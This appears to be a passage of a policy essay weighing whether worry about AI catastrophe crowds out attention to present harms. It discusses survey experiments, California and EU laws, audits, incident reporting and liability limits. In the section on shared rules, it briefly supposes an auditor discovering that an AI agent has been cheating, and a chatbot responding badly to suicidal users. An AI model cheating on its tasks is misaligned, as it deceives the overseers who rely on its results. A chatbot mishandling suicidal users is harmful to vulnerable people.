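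The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms stayed high. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about present harms than about existential ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The sample was large and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so the study is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up.

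The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. Reading a few headlines is also far less exposure than years of news coverage. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with 20 days for hearings on AI can't spend the same day on both superintelligence and benefits software. Research budgets and regulators' staff are limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

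The total isn't necessarily fixed for institutions either. Interest in AGI might lead a parliament to hold 30 days of hearings instead of 20, with some of the extra time going to present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this view. Researchers could test it by comparing how legislatures and grant-makers divided their time and money before and after the warnings of 2023. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't test it because none of their participants was setting a budget.

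In autumn 2025 California adopted both its law on frontier models and a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature therefore addressed a possible catastrophe and a present harm in the same session, though it might have done more about present harms if it had ignored catastrophic risks.

Fear of AGI was probably not why the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, although keeping to its timetable for general-purpose models makes this look like a better example of distraction. The official reasons for the delay were late standards and the cost to businesses. These may be incomplete, but pressure from companies that didn't want the cost is a more likely explanation than parliament's concern about superintelligence. The same regulation also banned intimate deepfakes, which were already harming people.

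People who worry mainly about AGI have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, but that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to take AI more seriously, so they have good reason to want effective campaigns, whichever risk they address.

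### Rules that could serve both concerns

A common reply to the distraction claim is that audits, incident reporting and liability reduce both kinds of danger. An auditor who examines how a company tests its models could find that an agent has been cheating, or that a chatbot responds badly to suicidal users. A reporting system could show regulators that the same fault is recurring. Companies that have to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent both kinds.

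This is true of such rules in general, but less so of the existing ones. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed the act's rules on catastrophic risk, so an auditor could approve the company without looking at how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. The reporting duty is also limited to catastrophic risk. Legislators could widen both at modest cost, because the audits and a system for receiving reports will already be in place.

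Liability law applies more widely. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt product liability rules that count software, including AI, as a product. This settles the question in Europe, while American courts are still considering it in the cases against OpenAI. The rules cover harm to individuals, so a bereaved family could bring a claim under them but a company such as Hugging Face could not.

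Liability also works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion can pay a family $10 million, but it can't pay $1 trillion to the victims of a collapsed power grid. Its owners can lose at most $50 billion, so they have too little reason to spend money preventing the larger loss. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though no insurer could cover the full $1 trillion either. For harm on that scale, governments need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

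Even when the same rules cover benefits software and frontier models, a regulator still has to set priorities. One with ten engineers, for example, has to decide how many will inspect each.
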